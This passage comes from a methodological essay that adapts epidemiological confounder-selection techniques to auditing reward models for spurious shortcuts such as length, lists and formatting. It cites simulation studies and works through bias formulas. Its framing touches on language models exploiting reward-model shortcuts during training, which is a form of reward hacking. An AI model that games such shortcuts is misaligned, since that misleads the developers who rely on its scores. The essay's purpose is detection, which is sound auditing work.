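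| 1. Define data dimensions | prescriptions, diagnoses, procedures | formatting, vocabulary, tone, autoencoder features, origin of the text |
| 2. Filter by prevalence | keep the 200 most common codes in each dimension | keep the most common features in each family |
| 3. Assess recurrence | code appears at least once, at least the median number of times, at least the 75th percentile | any bold text, at least the median amount, at least the 75th percentile |
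| 4. Rank | Bross formula applied to drug and illness | Bross formula applied to correctness and high score |
| 5. Keep the top of the list | usually 200 to 500 indicators | as many as the auditor can test |

In a typical American database with five dimensions, the defaults produce 200 × 3 × 5 = 3,000 yes-or-no indicators, and the program keeps 500 of them (Le, Poole and colleagues, 2013, *Effects of aggregation of drug and diagnostic codes*). Researchers then add the covariates they consider medically important, estimate each patient's probability of treatment by logistic regression, and match or weight the patients using that probability.

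Most of this applies to text, but the prevalence filter is hard to justify. It saves computation when a database has tens of thousands of codes, but automatically generated lists of text features often contain only a few hundred. Epidemiologists also disagree about the filter, because a code can be rare overall and still be far more common among treated patients than among untreated ones. *A Targeted Approach to Confounder Selection for High-Dimensional Data* (Haris and Platt, 2021) recommends leaving it out.

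Grouping is another way to handle rare codes. Le and colleagues merged drugs into chemical subgroups and diagnoses into broad categories, which reduced the remaining confounding by 9% to 19% across six test conditions. An auditor could similarly merge individual emojis into a single "any emoji" feature. But if the members of a group have different effects, adjusting for the group leaves some confounding.

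Tazare and colleagues illustrate the procedure with patients taking the heart drugs clopidogrel and aspirin. They tested whether acid-reducing drugs raised these patients' risk of a heart attack, and expected no effect. The unadjusted hazard ratio was 1.23, meaning a 23% higher rate of heart attacks. Adjusting for ten hand-picked covariates lowered it to 1.17, and adding the 500 top-ranked indicators lowered it to 1.00. The ratio was 1.07 with 100 indicators, 1.02 with 250 and 1.03 with 750.

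Adjusting for only the top three indicators gave a hazard ratio of 1.12, so most of the confounding came from many weaker indicators further down the list. This doesn't matter to an epidemiologist, who wants the adjusted hazard ratio and seldom needs to interpret individual indicators. But someone looking for shortcuts needs the list itself, which is much less useful when the confounding is spread over hundreds of indicators.

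### The Bross formula

The fourth step uses a formula that Irwin Bross published in 1966. Suppose that correctness had no effect on the score, and that a response has a probability q of a high score without some feature and q × RR with it. RR is the risk ratio. If a share P₁ of the correct responses and a share P₀ of the incorrect responses have the feature, then correct responses get a high score with probability q[P₁(RR − 1) + 1], and incorrect ones with probability q[P₀(RR − 1) + 1]. Dividing the first by the second cancels q:

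Bias = [P₁(RR − 1) + 1] / [P₀(RR − 1) + 1]

The result is the apparent effect of correctness that the feature would create on its own. A value of 1 means no distortion. The procedure ranks features by the absolute value of this value's logarithm, as Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025) show in their *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*. A bias of 0.5 therefore ranks as high as a bias of 2.

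Suppose 60% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones contain a list, and a list multiplies the chance of a high score by 1.5. The bias is (0.6 × 0.5 + 1)/(0.3 × 0.5 + 1) = 1.30/1.15, or 1.13. Now suppose a rare phrase appears in 5% of correct responses and 1% of incorrect ones, and triples the chance of a high score. Its bias is 1.10/1.02, or 1.08. The list ranks higher, even though the phrase has a much larger effect when it occurs and is five times as common in correct responses as in incorrect ones.

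A feature that is equally common in both groups, as redundant spaces probably are, has a bias of 1 no matter how strongly it affects the score.

This order makes sense for a medical database, where patients' histories are fixed and a rare diagnosis can therefore explain only a small part of the difference between two groups. Training against a score, however, changes how common the features are. Suppose that half of the responses are correct, so lists start at 45% and the rare phrase at 3%, and that a list adds 0.2 to the score and the phrase adds 0.6. In the idealised solution for RLHF, training multiplies the odds of each feature by exp(effect/β). At β = 0.1, lists rise to 86% of responses and the phrase to 93%. Lists then contribute 0.08 to the rise in the average score, while the phrase contributes 0.54, more than six times as much, despite its lower Bross rank.

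An auditor who expects the score to be optimised should therefore also rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the score, regardless of how common they are. This second ranking is noisier because a rare feature's effect is estimated from few responses.

The assumption that the exposure has no effect also fits reward models poorly. It is a reasonable starting point for a suspected side effect of a drug, but a reward model is supposed to respond to correctness. Suppose half of all responses are correct, correct responses get a high score 80% of the time and incorrect ones 40%, and some harmless feature appears in 60% of correct and 30% of incorrect responses. Two thirds of the responses with the feature are then correct, against 36% of those without it. High scores are therefore 1.22 times as common among responses with the feature, although the feature has no effect on the score.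 Putting 1.22 into the formula gives a bias of 1.06, almost as large as that of the rare phrase. Estimating the risk ratio separately for correct and incorrect responses avoids the error, because the ratio is 1 in both groups.

The original formula also requires every feature to be a yes-or-no indicator. Haris and Platt generalise it to features with any range of values. For each feature, they estimate the average outcome at each of its values, then compare the mean of those estimates between the exposed and the unexposed. If the score rises by 0.1 for every 100 words, and correct responses average 300 words and incorrect ones 220, length gets a value of 0.08. The same calculation works for an autoencoder feature's activation, or for a group of related features at once. The generalised formula replaces the three recurrence indicators, which are hard to interpret when one ranks 12th and another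 340th.

Both versions consider one feature at a time, so a feature may rank high only because it occurs with another. Haris and Platt compare this to running many single-variable regressions instead of one regression with all the variables. They argue that it can still be adequate for ranking. In a simple linear model with independent covariates, the value grows with both the feature's link to the exposure and its effect on the outcome. Text features are rarely independent, so some high-ranking features will be redundant.

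### Three rules for choosing an adjustment set

When estimating the effect of one suspected feature, that feature is the exposure and the other candidates are possible controls. Epidemiologists commonly use three rules to choose among these controls. Guo and colleagues state the conditions each rule needs to give a sufficient adjustment set.

| Rule | Variables it selects | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
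| Common-cause criterion | causes of both the exposure and the outcome | the data contain every relevant covariate that precedes the exposure |
| Pre-treatment criterion | everything measured that precedes the exposure | the measured covariates, taken all together, are sufficient |
| Disjunctive cause criterion | earlier causes of the exposure, the outcome or both | at least some subset of the measured covariates is sufficient |

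The assumptions become weaker down the table. The last, that some subset of the candidate controls suffices, is the weakest possible, because without it no choice of controls can succeed. The disjunctive rule also needs the technical condition that separate effects do not cancel exactly.

Suppose the language model that wrote a response affects both the response's length and its accuracy, and accuracy affects the score (length ← author → accuracy → score). Even if the dataset does not record the author, adjusting for accuracy blocks the back-door path. The common-cause criterion excludes accuracy because it does not cause length, so the estimate stays confounded. The disjunctive criterion includes accuracy because it causes the score. The pre-treatment criterion would include it too if accuracy counted as earlier than length, but that criterion can also include colliders.

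Inoue and colleagues recommend modifying the disjunctive rule to exclude instruments and include proxies for unmeasured common causes. In a text audit, a judge's verdict would be such a proxy, standing in for true accuracy.

All three rules require an order of events. The prompt, its topic, the author and the sampling settings clearly precede the response, but the properties of a finished text have no such order among themselves. Epidemiologists have the same problem when a survey records exercise and obesity on the same day, since obesity may be a cause or a result of inactivity. Inoue and colleagues note that the usual advice then is to report the estimate both with and without the doubtful variable, which is practical for two or three such variables but not for two hundred.

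The disjunctive rule also requires a list of the causes of the score, which is what the audit is supposed to produce. Auditors will therefore often resort to statistical selection, using the data to identify which variables are related to the exposure and which to the score.

### Why the overlap of two lists can fail

An intuitive way to select controls is to list the variables that predict the exposure and those that predict the outcome, then keep the variables on both lists, because a confounder has to be related to both.

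In the earlier graph with author, length and accuracy, suppose two authors each wrote half of the responses. Author A's responses are long 80% of the time and accurate 80% of the time. Author B's are long 20% of the time and accurate 20% of the time. Within each author's responses, length and accuracy are unrelated. Accurate responses score 1.0 higher, and length has no effect on the score.

Only the author goes on the first list, because accuracy doesn't help predict length once the author is known. Only accuracy goes on the second, because the author doesn't help predict the score once length and accuracy are known. The lists share no variables, so the analyst adjusts for nothing. But author A wrote 80% of the long responses, so 68% of long responses are accurate, compared with 32% of short ones. The analyst therefore estimates that length adds 0.36 to the score, when its true effect is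 zero.

Adjusting for either variable or both would have been enough. Guo and colleagues use a graph with this structure to show that the overlap of the two lists can be insufficient even when the data contain every relevant variable, whereas their union is sufficient if the full set of candidates is. Applying the tests in sequence also works, e.g. first finding the candidates that predict length, then testing only those against the score. In small samples, statistical tests can miss real relationships, and all of these methods then select too few variables.

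In *Confounder Selection via Support Intersection*, Lee and Zhu (2021) defend adjusting only for the overlap. They argue that hundreds of variables may predict the exposure or the outcome while only a few predict both, so the union can be too large to estimate well. Their method penalises the product of a variable's two coefficients, so either coefficient can be large if the other is near zero. However, they assume that a variable that predicts only the exposure has no other route to the outcome. This assumption fails in the example, where the author also affects the score through accuracy. Since a property of text often has several routes to the outcome, the union seems the safer default.

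### Double selection

Economists have developed the union into a method with statistical guarantees. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012) introduced it in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*. It relies on the lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those variables from the model. With length as the exposure, the steps are:

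1. Fit a lasso that predicts length from all the other candidates, and note which variables keep a nonzero coefficient.
2. Fit a second lasso that predicts the score from the same candidates, and note the survivors again.
3. Run an ordinary regression of the score on length and on every variable that survived either lasso. The coefficient of length is the estimate.

The first step matters because omitting a variable that hardly affects the score can make a correlated feature look like a bias. Suppose that in 400 responses, length and technical vocabulary, both scaled to a variance of 1, have a correlation of 0.8. Vocabulary adds 0.15 to the score per unit, length adds nothing, and the remaining noise has a variance of 1. In a regression with both variables, the standard error for vocabulary is 0.083, so its coefficient is typically about 1.8 standard errors from zero, and a conventional test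 would usually drop it. Without vocabulary in the regression, the expected coefficient on length rises from zero to 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, with a standard error of 0.05. That is 2.4 standard errors from zero, so an auditor would probably report a length bias that does not exist.

Double selection keeps vocabulary because vocabulary predicts length so well. Both lassos drop a variable only if it is weakly related to both length and the score, and the bias from omitting it is roughly the product of the two relationships. If each is 0.1, the bias is 0.01, a fifth of the standard error, so the method tolerates some mistakes in selection. Collecting more data does not fix the version that selects on the outcome alone. The *Supplementary Appendix* (2013) by Belloni and colleagues shows that the largest effect a standard selection method will miss shrinks slightly more slowly than the standard error,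 so the bias does not become negligible relative to it.

Belloni and colleagues tested double selection on a 2001 study by Donohue and Levitt, which attributed part of the fall in American crime to legalised abortion. The original analysis used eight controls, while double selection selected between eight and fourteen, depending on the type of crime. With these controls, the estimated effect became too imprecise to support a conclusion. The most important addition was each state's initial abortion rate, which may reflect other lasting differences between states. Donohue and Levitt had checked their result with several sets of controls without finding the problem.

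The guarantees depend on approximate sparsity, meaning that a fairly small number of controls captures nearly all the confounding, although the analyst does not know in advance which ones. A reward model may not meet this condition. A large network may respond slightly to thousands of properties of a text, and if many of these also correlate with length, no short list of controls will capture them.

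### Outcome-adaptive lasso and stability

Double selection also keeps variables that predict the exposure and have nothing to do with the outcome. These include instruments, which can do harm. The outcome-adaptive lasso, which Shortreed and Ertefaie published in 2017, removes them. Choi and Brookhart (2025) explain the method in *Modeling Versus Balancing Approaches to Addressing Instrumental Variables in Weighting*. It begins with a regression of the outcome on the exposure and all the covariates, giving each covariate j an outcome coefficient aⱼ. A lasso then predicts the exposure, with the penalty

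λ × Σ |aⱼ|^(−γ) × |bⱼ|

where bⱼ is the covariate's coefficient in the model of the exposure, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a covariate with an outcome coefficient of 0.5 has a weight of 4, and one with a coefficient of 0.05 has a weight of 400. The second will almost certainly leave the model, however well it predicts the exposure. The method aims to retain confounders and variables that affect only the outcome, since the latter make the estimate more precise.

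The two methods protect against opposite mistakes. In the vocabulary example, double selection keeps the variable because it correlates with length, while the outcome-adaptive lasso gives it a penalty weight of about 44 and may well drop it. Double selection is preferable if the auditor mainly wants to avoid falsely reporting length bias. The outcome-adaptive lasso is more attractive if the candidate list contains many facts about how a response was produced, such as a random word limit in the prompt.

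The original version assumes a yes-or-no exposure, such as the presence of bold text. For exposures with a range of values, such as length, *A doubly robust estimator for continuous treatments in high dimensions* replaces the regression coefficients with a measure of association that also detects curved relationships.

A method by Loh and Vansteelandt, which Choi and Brookhart also test, selects covariates by how stable the effect estimate is. It orders the covariates by their associations with the exposure and the outcome, estimates the effect with the first covariate, the first two, the first three and so on, and chooses the smallest set in the region where the estimate changes least. Once the set is sufficient to control confounding, further covariates should make little difference. Tazare and colleagues draw a similar curve of estimates for the heart-drug study, and it levels off between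 250 and 600 indicators. A level curve is reassuring but doesn't prove that the set is sufficient, because the estimate can also settle at the wrong value if the list lacks an important confounder.

### What the simulations found

The true effect is rarely known in real data, so methodologists compare these methods on simulated data. In *Is there a competitive advantage to using multivariate statistical or machine learning methods*, Karim and Lei (2025) tested whether machine learning improves on the Bross ranking. They kept the real covariates from an American health survey and simulated outcomes in which obesity had no effect on diabetes. Each of the 500 simulated datasets had 3,000 people and 142 yes-or-no indicators, of which 94 influenced the outcome through a combined measure of illness and 48 were noise. The table shows the average error in the estimated difference in risk, where zero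 is correct.

| Selection method | Exposure and outcome both common (30%) | Rare exposure (5%) | Rare outcome (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, all 142 indicators | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | −0.0093 |
| Top 100 by Bross formula | −0.0001 | 0.0035 | −0.0088 |
| Bross formula, then lasso | 0.0016 | 0.0049 | −0.0082 |
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 0.0074 | 0.0259 | −0.0061 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.0287 | 0.0408 | 0.0362 |

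The differences among the first three rows in the first two scenarios could be random variation across the 500 runs. XGBoost had the lowest mean squared error when the exposure was common, because its estimates varied less, but its bias was much larger when the exposure was rare. Forward selection, a decades-old method that adds one variable at a time, had the lowest mean squared error in that scenario. Many suspicious features of text are also rare.

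Karim and Lei also compared which indicators each method chose in the real survey data. Between 69% and 79% of the indicators selected by the other methods were also in the Bross top 100, and Karim and Lei call this moderate consistency. But the top 100 contains 70% of all 142 indicators, so a random selection would have overlapped by about 70%. The methods produced similar estimates, with odds ratios between 1.50 and 1.56, but agreed on individual indicators little more than chance would predict. This disagreement matters little for estimating an effect, but it makes the selected indicators less reliable as a list of suspect features.

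More elaborate estimators did not clearly help either. In a companion study with the same simulation design, *How Effective Are Machine Learning and Doubly Robust Estimators*, Karim and Lei (2025) measured coverage, which is how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. When exposure and outcome were common, coverage was 97% for standard methods that used the indicators and about 6% for methods that ignored them. Targeted maximum likelihood estimation, which models both the exposure and the outcome, had roughly 92% coverage with three learning algorithms. Adding XGBoost as a fourth reduced this to 71%, and reduced the coverage of the super learner, another machine-learning method, to 15%.

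Other simulations record which variables each method selects. Baldé and Ghosh (2023), in *Ultra-high dimensional confounder selection algorithms comparison with application to radiomics data*, simulated 300 patients with 1,000 covariates, of which two were confounders, two affected only the outcome and two affected only the exposure. A first screen reduced the 1,000 covariates to 52. The outcome-adaptive lasso then selected the confounders and the outcome-only variables with high probability, but it also selected each exposure-only or irrelevant variable 15–25% of the time. With 46 irrelevant variables left after the screen, that is about 7 to 12 unnecessary controls in a typical run. When every pair of covariates had a correlation of 0.75, the rate rose to 25–35%. A competing method, causal ball screening, selected unwanted variables at least twice as often.

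Haris and Platt's generalised Bross ranking performed best in their own simulations, which had 500 observations and either 30 or 1,000 covariates. The outcome-adaptive lasso was close behind when all relationships were linear, but clearly worse when they were curved. Part of its disadvantage came from selecting variables that affect only the outcome, which Haris and Platt count as errors because they are not confounders. In an audit of a reward model, a feature that changes the score but is unrelated to correctness is the most exploitable kind of shortcut, so some of the selections counted as errors here would be among the most useful findings.

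Keeping such variables also helps when estimating the effect. *G-computation, propensity score-based methods, and targeted maximum likelihood estimator for causal inference*, another simulation study, found that adjusting for all causes of the outcome improved the estimate, provided that the models were correctly specified and every kind of subject had some chance of being exposed and some chance of being unexposed. When some subjects are almost certain to be exposed, or almost certain not to be, weighting becomes unstable. Choi and Brookhart simulated this situation with 20 or 40 covariates, six of which mattered. Methods that calculate balancing weights directly generally had smaller errors than either the outcome-adaptive lasso or stability-based selection, especially with strong instruments and highly correlated covariates.

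A ranking can also change with the sample. Le and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from a database of 18,829 patients and reran the high-dimensional propensity score. On average, it reselected 65% of the covariates it had chosen in the full data when run on half of the patients, and 41% when run on a fifth. An auditor should repeat the ranking on random subsets of the responses and report how often each feature stays near the top.

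### Sufficiency remains an assumption

None of these methods can establish that the measured covariates are sufficient. They choose among the variables in the dataset, and two datasets with identical measured variables can have different unmeasured confounding. Learning the causal graph from the data first does not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues point out that several graphs usually fit the same data, and that the algorithms for finding them need strong assumptions, such as that there are no hidden variables.

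Le and colleagues studied an effect that randomised trials had already measured. In those trials, the painkiller celecoxib roughly halved the risk of stomach complications relative to older painkillers (risk ratio about 0.50). In the insurance data, the unadjusted ratio was 1.05, probably because doctors gave celecoxib to patients who were already at higher risk. Adjusting for the high-dimensional propensity score, together with age, sex and year, lowered the ratio only to 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.37). On the logarithmic scale, automated selection from thousands of indicators closed less than a fifth of the gap to the trial result. Researchers with only the insurance data could not have known how much of the gap remained.

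An analyst can at least calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away an effect. Inoue and colleagues recommend reporting the E-value, which for a risk ratio RR above 1 is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). If bold text appears to make a high score 1.5 times as likely after adjustment, the E-value is 2.4. An unmeasured property of the text could explain the whole effect only if it had risk ratios of at least 2.4 with both bold text and a high score, or a weaker link with one and a stronger link with the other. Whether such a property is plausible depends on the texts, but the overall care someone took in writing the response might well be linked that strongly to both.

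## Variables that should not be adjusted for

Screening in health records can keep effects of the treatment off the list of controls by using only data from before the treatment. *Head to head comparison of the propensity score and the high-dimensional propensity*, for example, took its candidate covariates from the year before each patient entered the study. The features of a finished text have no time order, so an auditor of a reward model can apply this rule only to variables such as the prompt, the language model that wrote the response and, when the outcome is a human label, the annotator. Language models do write words in order, so an opening greeting precedes the rest of the response, but most candidate features describe the response as a whole.

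Some medical data have the same gap. In *Propensity Score-Based Approaches in High Dimension for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection*, Courtois, Pariente and colleagues (2018) searched 382,484 French reports of suspected side effects to find drugs that damage the liver. The candidate controls for each drug were the other drugs named in the reports, whether or not the patient had taken them earlier. Adjustment still helped, as regression on all the drugs at once and the better propensity-score methods classified known liver toxins and harmless drugs more accurately than a method that looked at one drug at a time.

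Adjustment can still help without a time order, but the auditor has to work out each variable's causal position some other way. Correlations alone are not enough, because colliders, instruments and mediators can all correlate with both the suspected feature and the score, just as confounders do.

### M-bias

Suppose that a writer's formatting style affects both the number of lists in a response and its length, and that factual depth affects both length and the score. The dataset records neither style nor depth, and lists have no effect on the score:

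lists ← style → length ← depth → score

Length is a collider on this path because a writer's liking for visual structure and the response's factual depth both increase it. The path is therefore closed unless we adjust for length, and a plain comparison of responses with many and few lists correctly shows no difference in score. But among responses of the same length, those with many lists tend to come from writers who like visual structure. That structure accounts for some of the length, so these responses contain less factual depth on average and score lower. Epidemiologists call this M-bias because the graph looks like the letter M when the two unmeasured causes are drawn at the top.

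In a linear model the size of the bias is easy to derive. Give every variable a variance of 1, and let a, b, c and d be the effects of style on lists, style on length, depth on length and depth on the score. Lists then have a correlation of ab with length and 0 with the score, and length has a correlation of cd with the score. The usual formula for a regression with two predictors gives lists a coefficient of

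(0 − ab × cd) / (1 − (ab)²) = −abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

which is the result that Ding and Miratrix (2014) report in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* With all four effects at 0.7, the coefficient is −0.24/0.76, or about −0.32, so the reward model seems to penalise lists quite heavily. With all four at 0.5 it is about −0.07, and at 0.3 it is −0.008.

### The dispute over adjusting for everything

Greenland, Pearl and Robins described this kind of bias in 1999, and Pearl has since warned repeatedly against adjusting for a variable merely because it precedes the treatment. Donald Rubin, who helped to invent the propensity score, disagreed. Rubin (2008) argued that researchers should design an observational study to resemble a randomised experiment before they look at any outcomes. Randomisation balances all pre-treatment characteristics on average, so in Rubin's view an observational study should balance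 every one that researchers can observe. Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, quotes Rubin as calling the alternative "non-scientific ad hockery".

The best-known example of an M-structure concerns smoking and lung cancer. Rubin would adjust for whether people wear seat belts. Pearl objected that seat-belt use may be a collider, because it may reflect both attitudes to social norms, which affect smoking, and attitudes to health, which affect lung cancer by other routes. Ding and Miratrix reply that the two attitudes probably share causes such as income and family background, and that attitudes to health surely affect smoking too. Either change to the graph creates confounding that adjusting for seat-belt use partly removes. They found similar problems with three other M-structures from the literature.

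Ding and Miratrix also argue that M-bias is usually small, because it is a product of four effects, whereas ordinary confounding is a product of two. Suppose length in the example also affects lists and the score, and all six effects are 0.2. Leaving length out then gives a bias of 0.056, and adjusting for it gives −0.0017. When they varied the six effects together, keeping them equal, adjusting gave the smaller bias over about 75% of the possible range. *Implications of M bias in epidemiologic studies* simulated 178 scenarios for large cohort studies, and according to Ding and Miratrix, the bias was small in most of them unless the collider was very strongly related to its unmeasured causes.

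At 0.7, style and depth together explain 98% of the variance in length. Ding and Miratrix consider such nearly deterministic structures rare in the social sciences, but they may be more common in text, because the length of a response is the sum of its parts and a few causes could explain most of it.

However, length often affects the score directly, and leaving it out then biases the estimate. If all four effects in the M-structure are 0.5 and length has a direct effect f on the score, the path lists ← style → length → score is open without adjustment and creates a bias of 0.25f. With adjustment, the bias is −0.07, as before. Leaving length out therefore causes the bias that is larger in size once f exceeds about 0.27. Adjusting for length is better for a reward model with a marked length bias, but it could produce a false finding about lists if developers have already corrected the model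 for length.

### Selection in filtered data

Restricting the data to responses that passed a filter can condition on a collider, even if the auditor never puts the collider in a regression. Suppose that half of all responses are correct, half are formatted, and the two properties are independent. If a developer discards the responses that have neither property, half of the formatted responses are still correct, but all of the remaining unformatted ones are correct, because an unformatted response could pass only by being correct.

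If the developer builds preference pairs from these responses and labellers judge only correctness, they will never prefer a formatted response to an unformatted one. A reward model that measures correctness imperfectly can then reduce its training error by penalising formatting, even though formatting was unrelated to correctness before the filter.

The filter can also mislead an audit, because it leaves no unformatted incorrect responses. If the score depends only on correctness, and correct responses score 1.0 higher, the formatted responses in the filtered data score 0.5 lower on average than the unformatted ones. Adjusting for correctness removes this spurious difference, but formatted and unformatted responses can then be compared only among correct responses. If the auditor has only a judge's error-prone verdicts on correctness, part of the difference will remain.

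Filters that use the score itself distort the estimate more, and adjusting for correctness doesn't fix this. Pearl gives a formula for a linear model in which the feature and the score both affect selection into the data. If each has a standardised effect of 0.5 on selection, and the feature has no effect on the score, conditioning on selection gives the feature an apparent effect of −0.33. Selection that depends on the score alone also distorts the estimate if the feature has a real effect. If the feature's true effect on the score is 0.5 and the score's effect on selection is 0.7, the estimate falls to 0.29. A dataset of responses that an earlier reward model rated highly could therefore make a real shortcut look weak, provided the two models' scores are closely related.

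If the unfiltered responses still exist, the auditor can avoid the problem by scoring them instead. The discarded responses will still have no human labels.

### Instruments and bias amplification

Let the instrument Z be an instruction in the prompt that asks for more or less detail, X the length of the response, Y the score, and U the care that went into the writing, which nobody measured. Length has no effect on the score in this example:

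X = 2Z + U + noise

Y = U + other noise

Z, U and the noise in X are independent and each have a variance of 1. The variance of length is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and its covariance with the score is 1. A regression of the score on length alone gives a coefficient of 1/6, all of which is bias. Among responses to the same instruction, the variance of length is only 2, but the covariance is still 1. Adjusting for the instruction therefore raises the bias to 1/2.

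The instruction varies independently of care, so the differences in length that it causes are as good as randomly assigned. Holding the instruction constant removes this variation, and care then accounts for half of the remaining variance in length, up from a sixth of the total. Pearl shows that in linear models adjustment multiplies the bias by 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the instrument explains. Here that share is two thirds, so the bias triples. The better an instrument predicts the feature, the more adjusting for it amplifies the bias. If there is no unmeasured confounding, there is no bias to amplify, and adjustment only makes the estimate less precise.

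*Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (Ding, VanderWeele and Robins, 2017) extends the result beyond linear models. Suppose the instrument and the unmeasured cause both make a binary feature more likely, without interacting, and the unmeasured cause also raises the outcome. Adjusting for the instrument then never reduces the bias. When all the variables are binary, amplification occurs in more than half of the possible combinations of probabilities. But Pearl constructs a nonlinear case in which adjustment reduces the bias, and another in which it creates bias where there was none.

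An algorithm cannot reliably recognise an instrument by its lack of any relationship with the score. In a regression of the score on both length and the instruction, the instruction gets a coefficient of −1, because at a given length, a response whose prompt asked for detail probably involved less care than one that grew long unprompted. The outcome-adaptive lasso, which drops variables with small outcome coefficients, would therefore tend to keep the instruction, even though keeping it does harm here. Pearl points out that when the confounder is unobserved and the treatment is continuous, no data on the instruction, length and score can distinguish an instrument from a variable that affects the outcome directly.

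The auditor can instead use the same instruction to estimate length's effect on the score. If each unit of length adds τ to the score, one unit of Z changes length by 2 and the score by 2τ. Dividing the change in score by the change in length gives τ, whatever effect care has. This works as long as the instruction changes the feature, is independent of the unmeasured causes of the score, and affects the score only through the feature.

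Assigning instructions at random ensures independence. The last condition is harder to meet because a reward model scores the response together with the prompt. If the prompt asks for brevity, a long answer may score lower because it violates the instruction, which is a direct effect of the instruction on the score. The auditor can prevent this effect by generating responses with the instruction and removing it from the prompt before scoring them.

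Removing it doesn't help when an instruction changes several features. Suppose a request for lists adds two lists and one passage of bold text to the typical response. Lists have no effect on the score, and each bold passage adds 0.3. Dividing the 0.3 increase in score by the two added lists gives a false effect of 0.15 per list. The instruction is now partly an instrument and partly a confounder, and whether to adjust for it depends on the balance between the two. In the example with care, adjusting for the instruction reduces the bias only if the instruction adds more than 1.0 to the score through other features.

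Instrumental estimates also need large samples. In simulations for *Assessing causal treatment effect estimation when using large observational datasets*, the true effect was 3.0, and regression with an unmeasured confounder gave 3.47 at every sample size. With 200,000 subjects, the instrumental estimate averaged 2.98, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across runs. With 2,000 subjects, the standard deviation was 2.53, which makes a single estimate nearly useless. An auditor who can easily generate responses can get large samples more readily than most medical researchers.

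Some language models write much longer responses than others, but they also differ in quality, so using the author model as an instrument for length can bias the estimate. *Instrumental variable analysis to estimate treatment effects* simulated a similar problem, with hospitals' preferences for a treatment as the instrument and a true effect of −0.5. The estimates were close to −0.5 when the preferences were unrelated to the hospitals' general effect on patients. When the correlation between the two was 0.3, the standard method gave −0.80, and when it was 0.5, the method gave −0.93.

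### Mediators

Suppose that adding caveats to a response raises its score by 0.1 directly and by another 0.2 because the response becomes longer, for a total effect of 0.3. Adjusting for length reduces the estimate to 0.1. Epidemiologists would call this over-adjustment if the goal was to estimate the total effect.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. The total effect, 0.3, is how much the score rises when a writer adds caveats and lets the response get longer, which is what a language model in training would gain from the habit. The direct effect, 0.1, is how much the score rises when the caveats replace other text of the same length. It also predicts the advantage that would remain if developers removed the reward for length and changed nothing else. The win rates that Movva and colleagues report with length held constant are closer to direct effects, so they may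 understate the total advantage of a feature that lengthens responses.

The direct effect is harder to estimate because the mediator may share an unmeasured cause with the score. If factual depth affects both length and the score, length is a collider on the path caveats → length ← depth → score. If each effect on this path is 0.5 and all variables are standardised, adjusting for length adds a bias of −0.125/0.75, or about −0.17. A true direct effect of 0.1 would then appear as a penalty of about 0.07. The total effect is still easy to estimate in this graph by leaving length out.

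Without a time order, the auditor may not know whether length is a mediator, a confounder, or both in a given dataset. Caveats make a response longer, and length then carries part of their effect. But a writer who has decided on a long response also has more room for caveats, and in that case length confounds the comparison.

### What automated selection lets in

Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021), in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, tested whether double selection, which keeps every variable that predicts the feature or the score, avoids harmful controls. They simulated datasets of 1,000 observations and 100 candidate controls, with a true effect of 1.0. In their main comparison, ten of the candidates were related to the treatment and the outcome, and the rest were noise. When the ten were confounders, the bias was zero to three decimal places. When the ten were colliders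 in M-structures, double selection usually selected all of them because they strongly predicted the treatment, and the bias was −0.120. A simpler lasso that selected controls using only the outcome usually selected five and had almost the same bias, −0.119.

The table shows how the bias of double selection grew with the number of harmful variables.

| Harmful variables among the 100 candidates | Colliders in M-structures | Mediators that share an unmeasured cause with the outcome |
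|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.054 | −0.134 |
| 5 | −0.105 | −0.401 |
| 10 | −0.120 | −0.534 |
| 50 | −0.134 | −0.728 |

The errors in the last column are measured against the direct effect. A single bad variable causes a disproportionate share of the error, so having mostly harmless candidates offers little protection. The M-structures also show that adjusting only for variables that precede the treatment would not be enough, because the collider can come before the treatment.

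Hünermund and colleagues then applied double selection to US data on the gender pay gap. The original study, by Blau and Kahn, had left out marital status because unobserved factors may influence both marriage and women's decisions about work. When Hünermund and colleagues added marital status to the candidate controls, double selection chose it in all six years of data. The estimated gaps were on average 10.6% larger than in ordinary regressions without marital status. Because the true gap is unknown, the comparison shows how sensitive the estimate is to one doubtful control, but not how far either estimate is from the truth.

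*Evaluating the Impact of Instrumental Variables in Propensity Score Models* (Tian, Pratt and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that added a simulated instrument to the records of about 77,000 patients who took one of two anticoagulants. All the automated propensity models kept the instrument in all 100 simulations, but it had little effect on the bias. The simulated outcomes had no unmeasured confounding, so there was almost no bias for the instrument to amplify.

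In a second, more informative test, Tian and colleagues estimated the drugs' effects on 49 real outcomes on which the two drugs should not differ, so any average effect reflects bias. With all 52,729 measured covariates available to the model, the average was −0.013 on the logarithmic scale. Adding an instrument moved it to between −0.016 and −0.020. The strongest instrument applied to 10% of patients and made one drug four times as likely, which by a rough calculation explains 17% of the variance in treatment. Under Pearl's linear formula, adjusting for an instrument of that strength would multiply the bias by only 1.2. A direct instruction about length could easily explain far more of the variance in length, as in the example above, in which case the medical result would not carry over.

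Tian and colleagues also found that removing a suspected instrument can make estimates worse. One of the drugs was new in 2010, so the calendar year predicted which drug a patient received, but it had no detectable association with the main outcome, gastrointestinal bleeding. Yet dropping all the calendar years from the model moved the average on the 49 outcomes from −0.013 to −0.042. The model that used only predictors of bleeding did even worse, at −0.089, perhaps because the variables that predict bleeding often differ from those that confound other outcomes.

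### Checks an auditor can run

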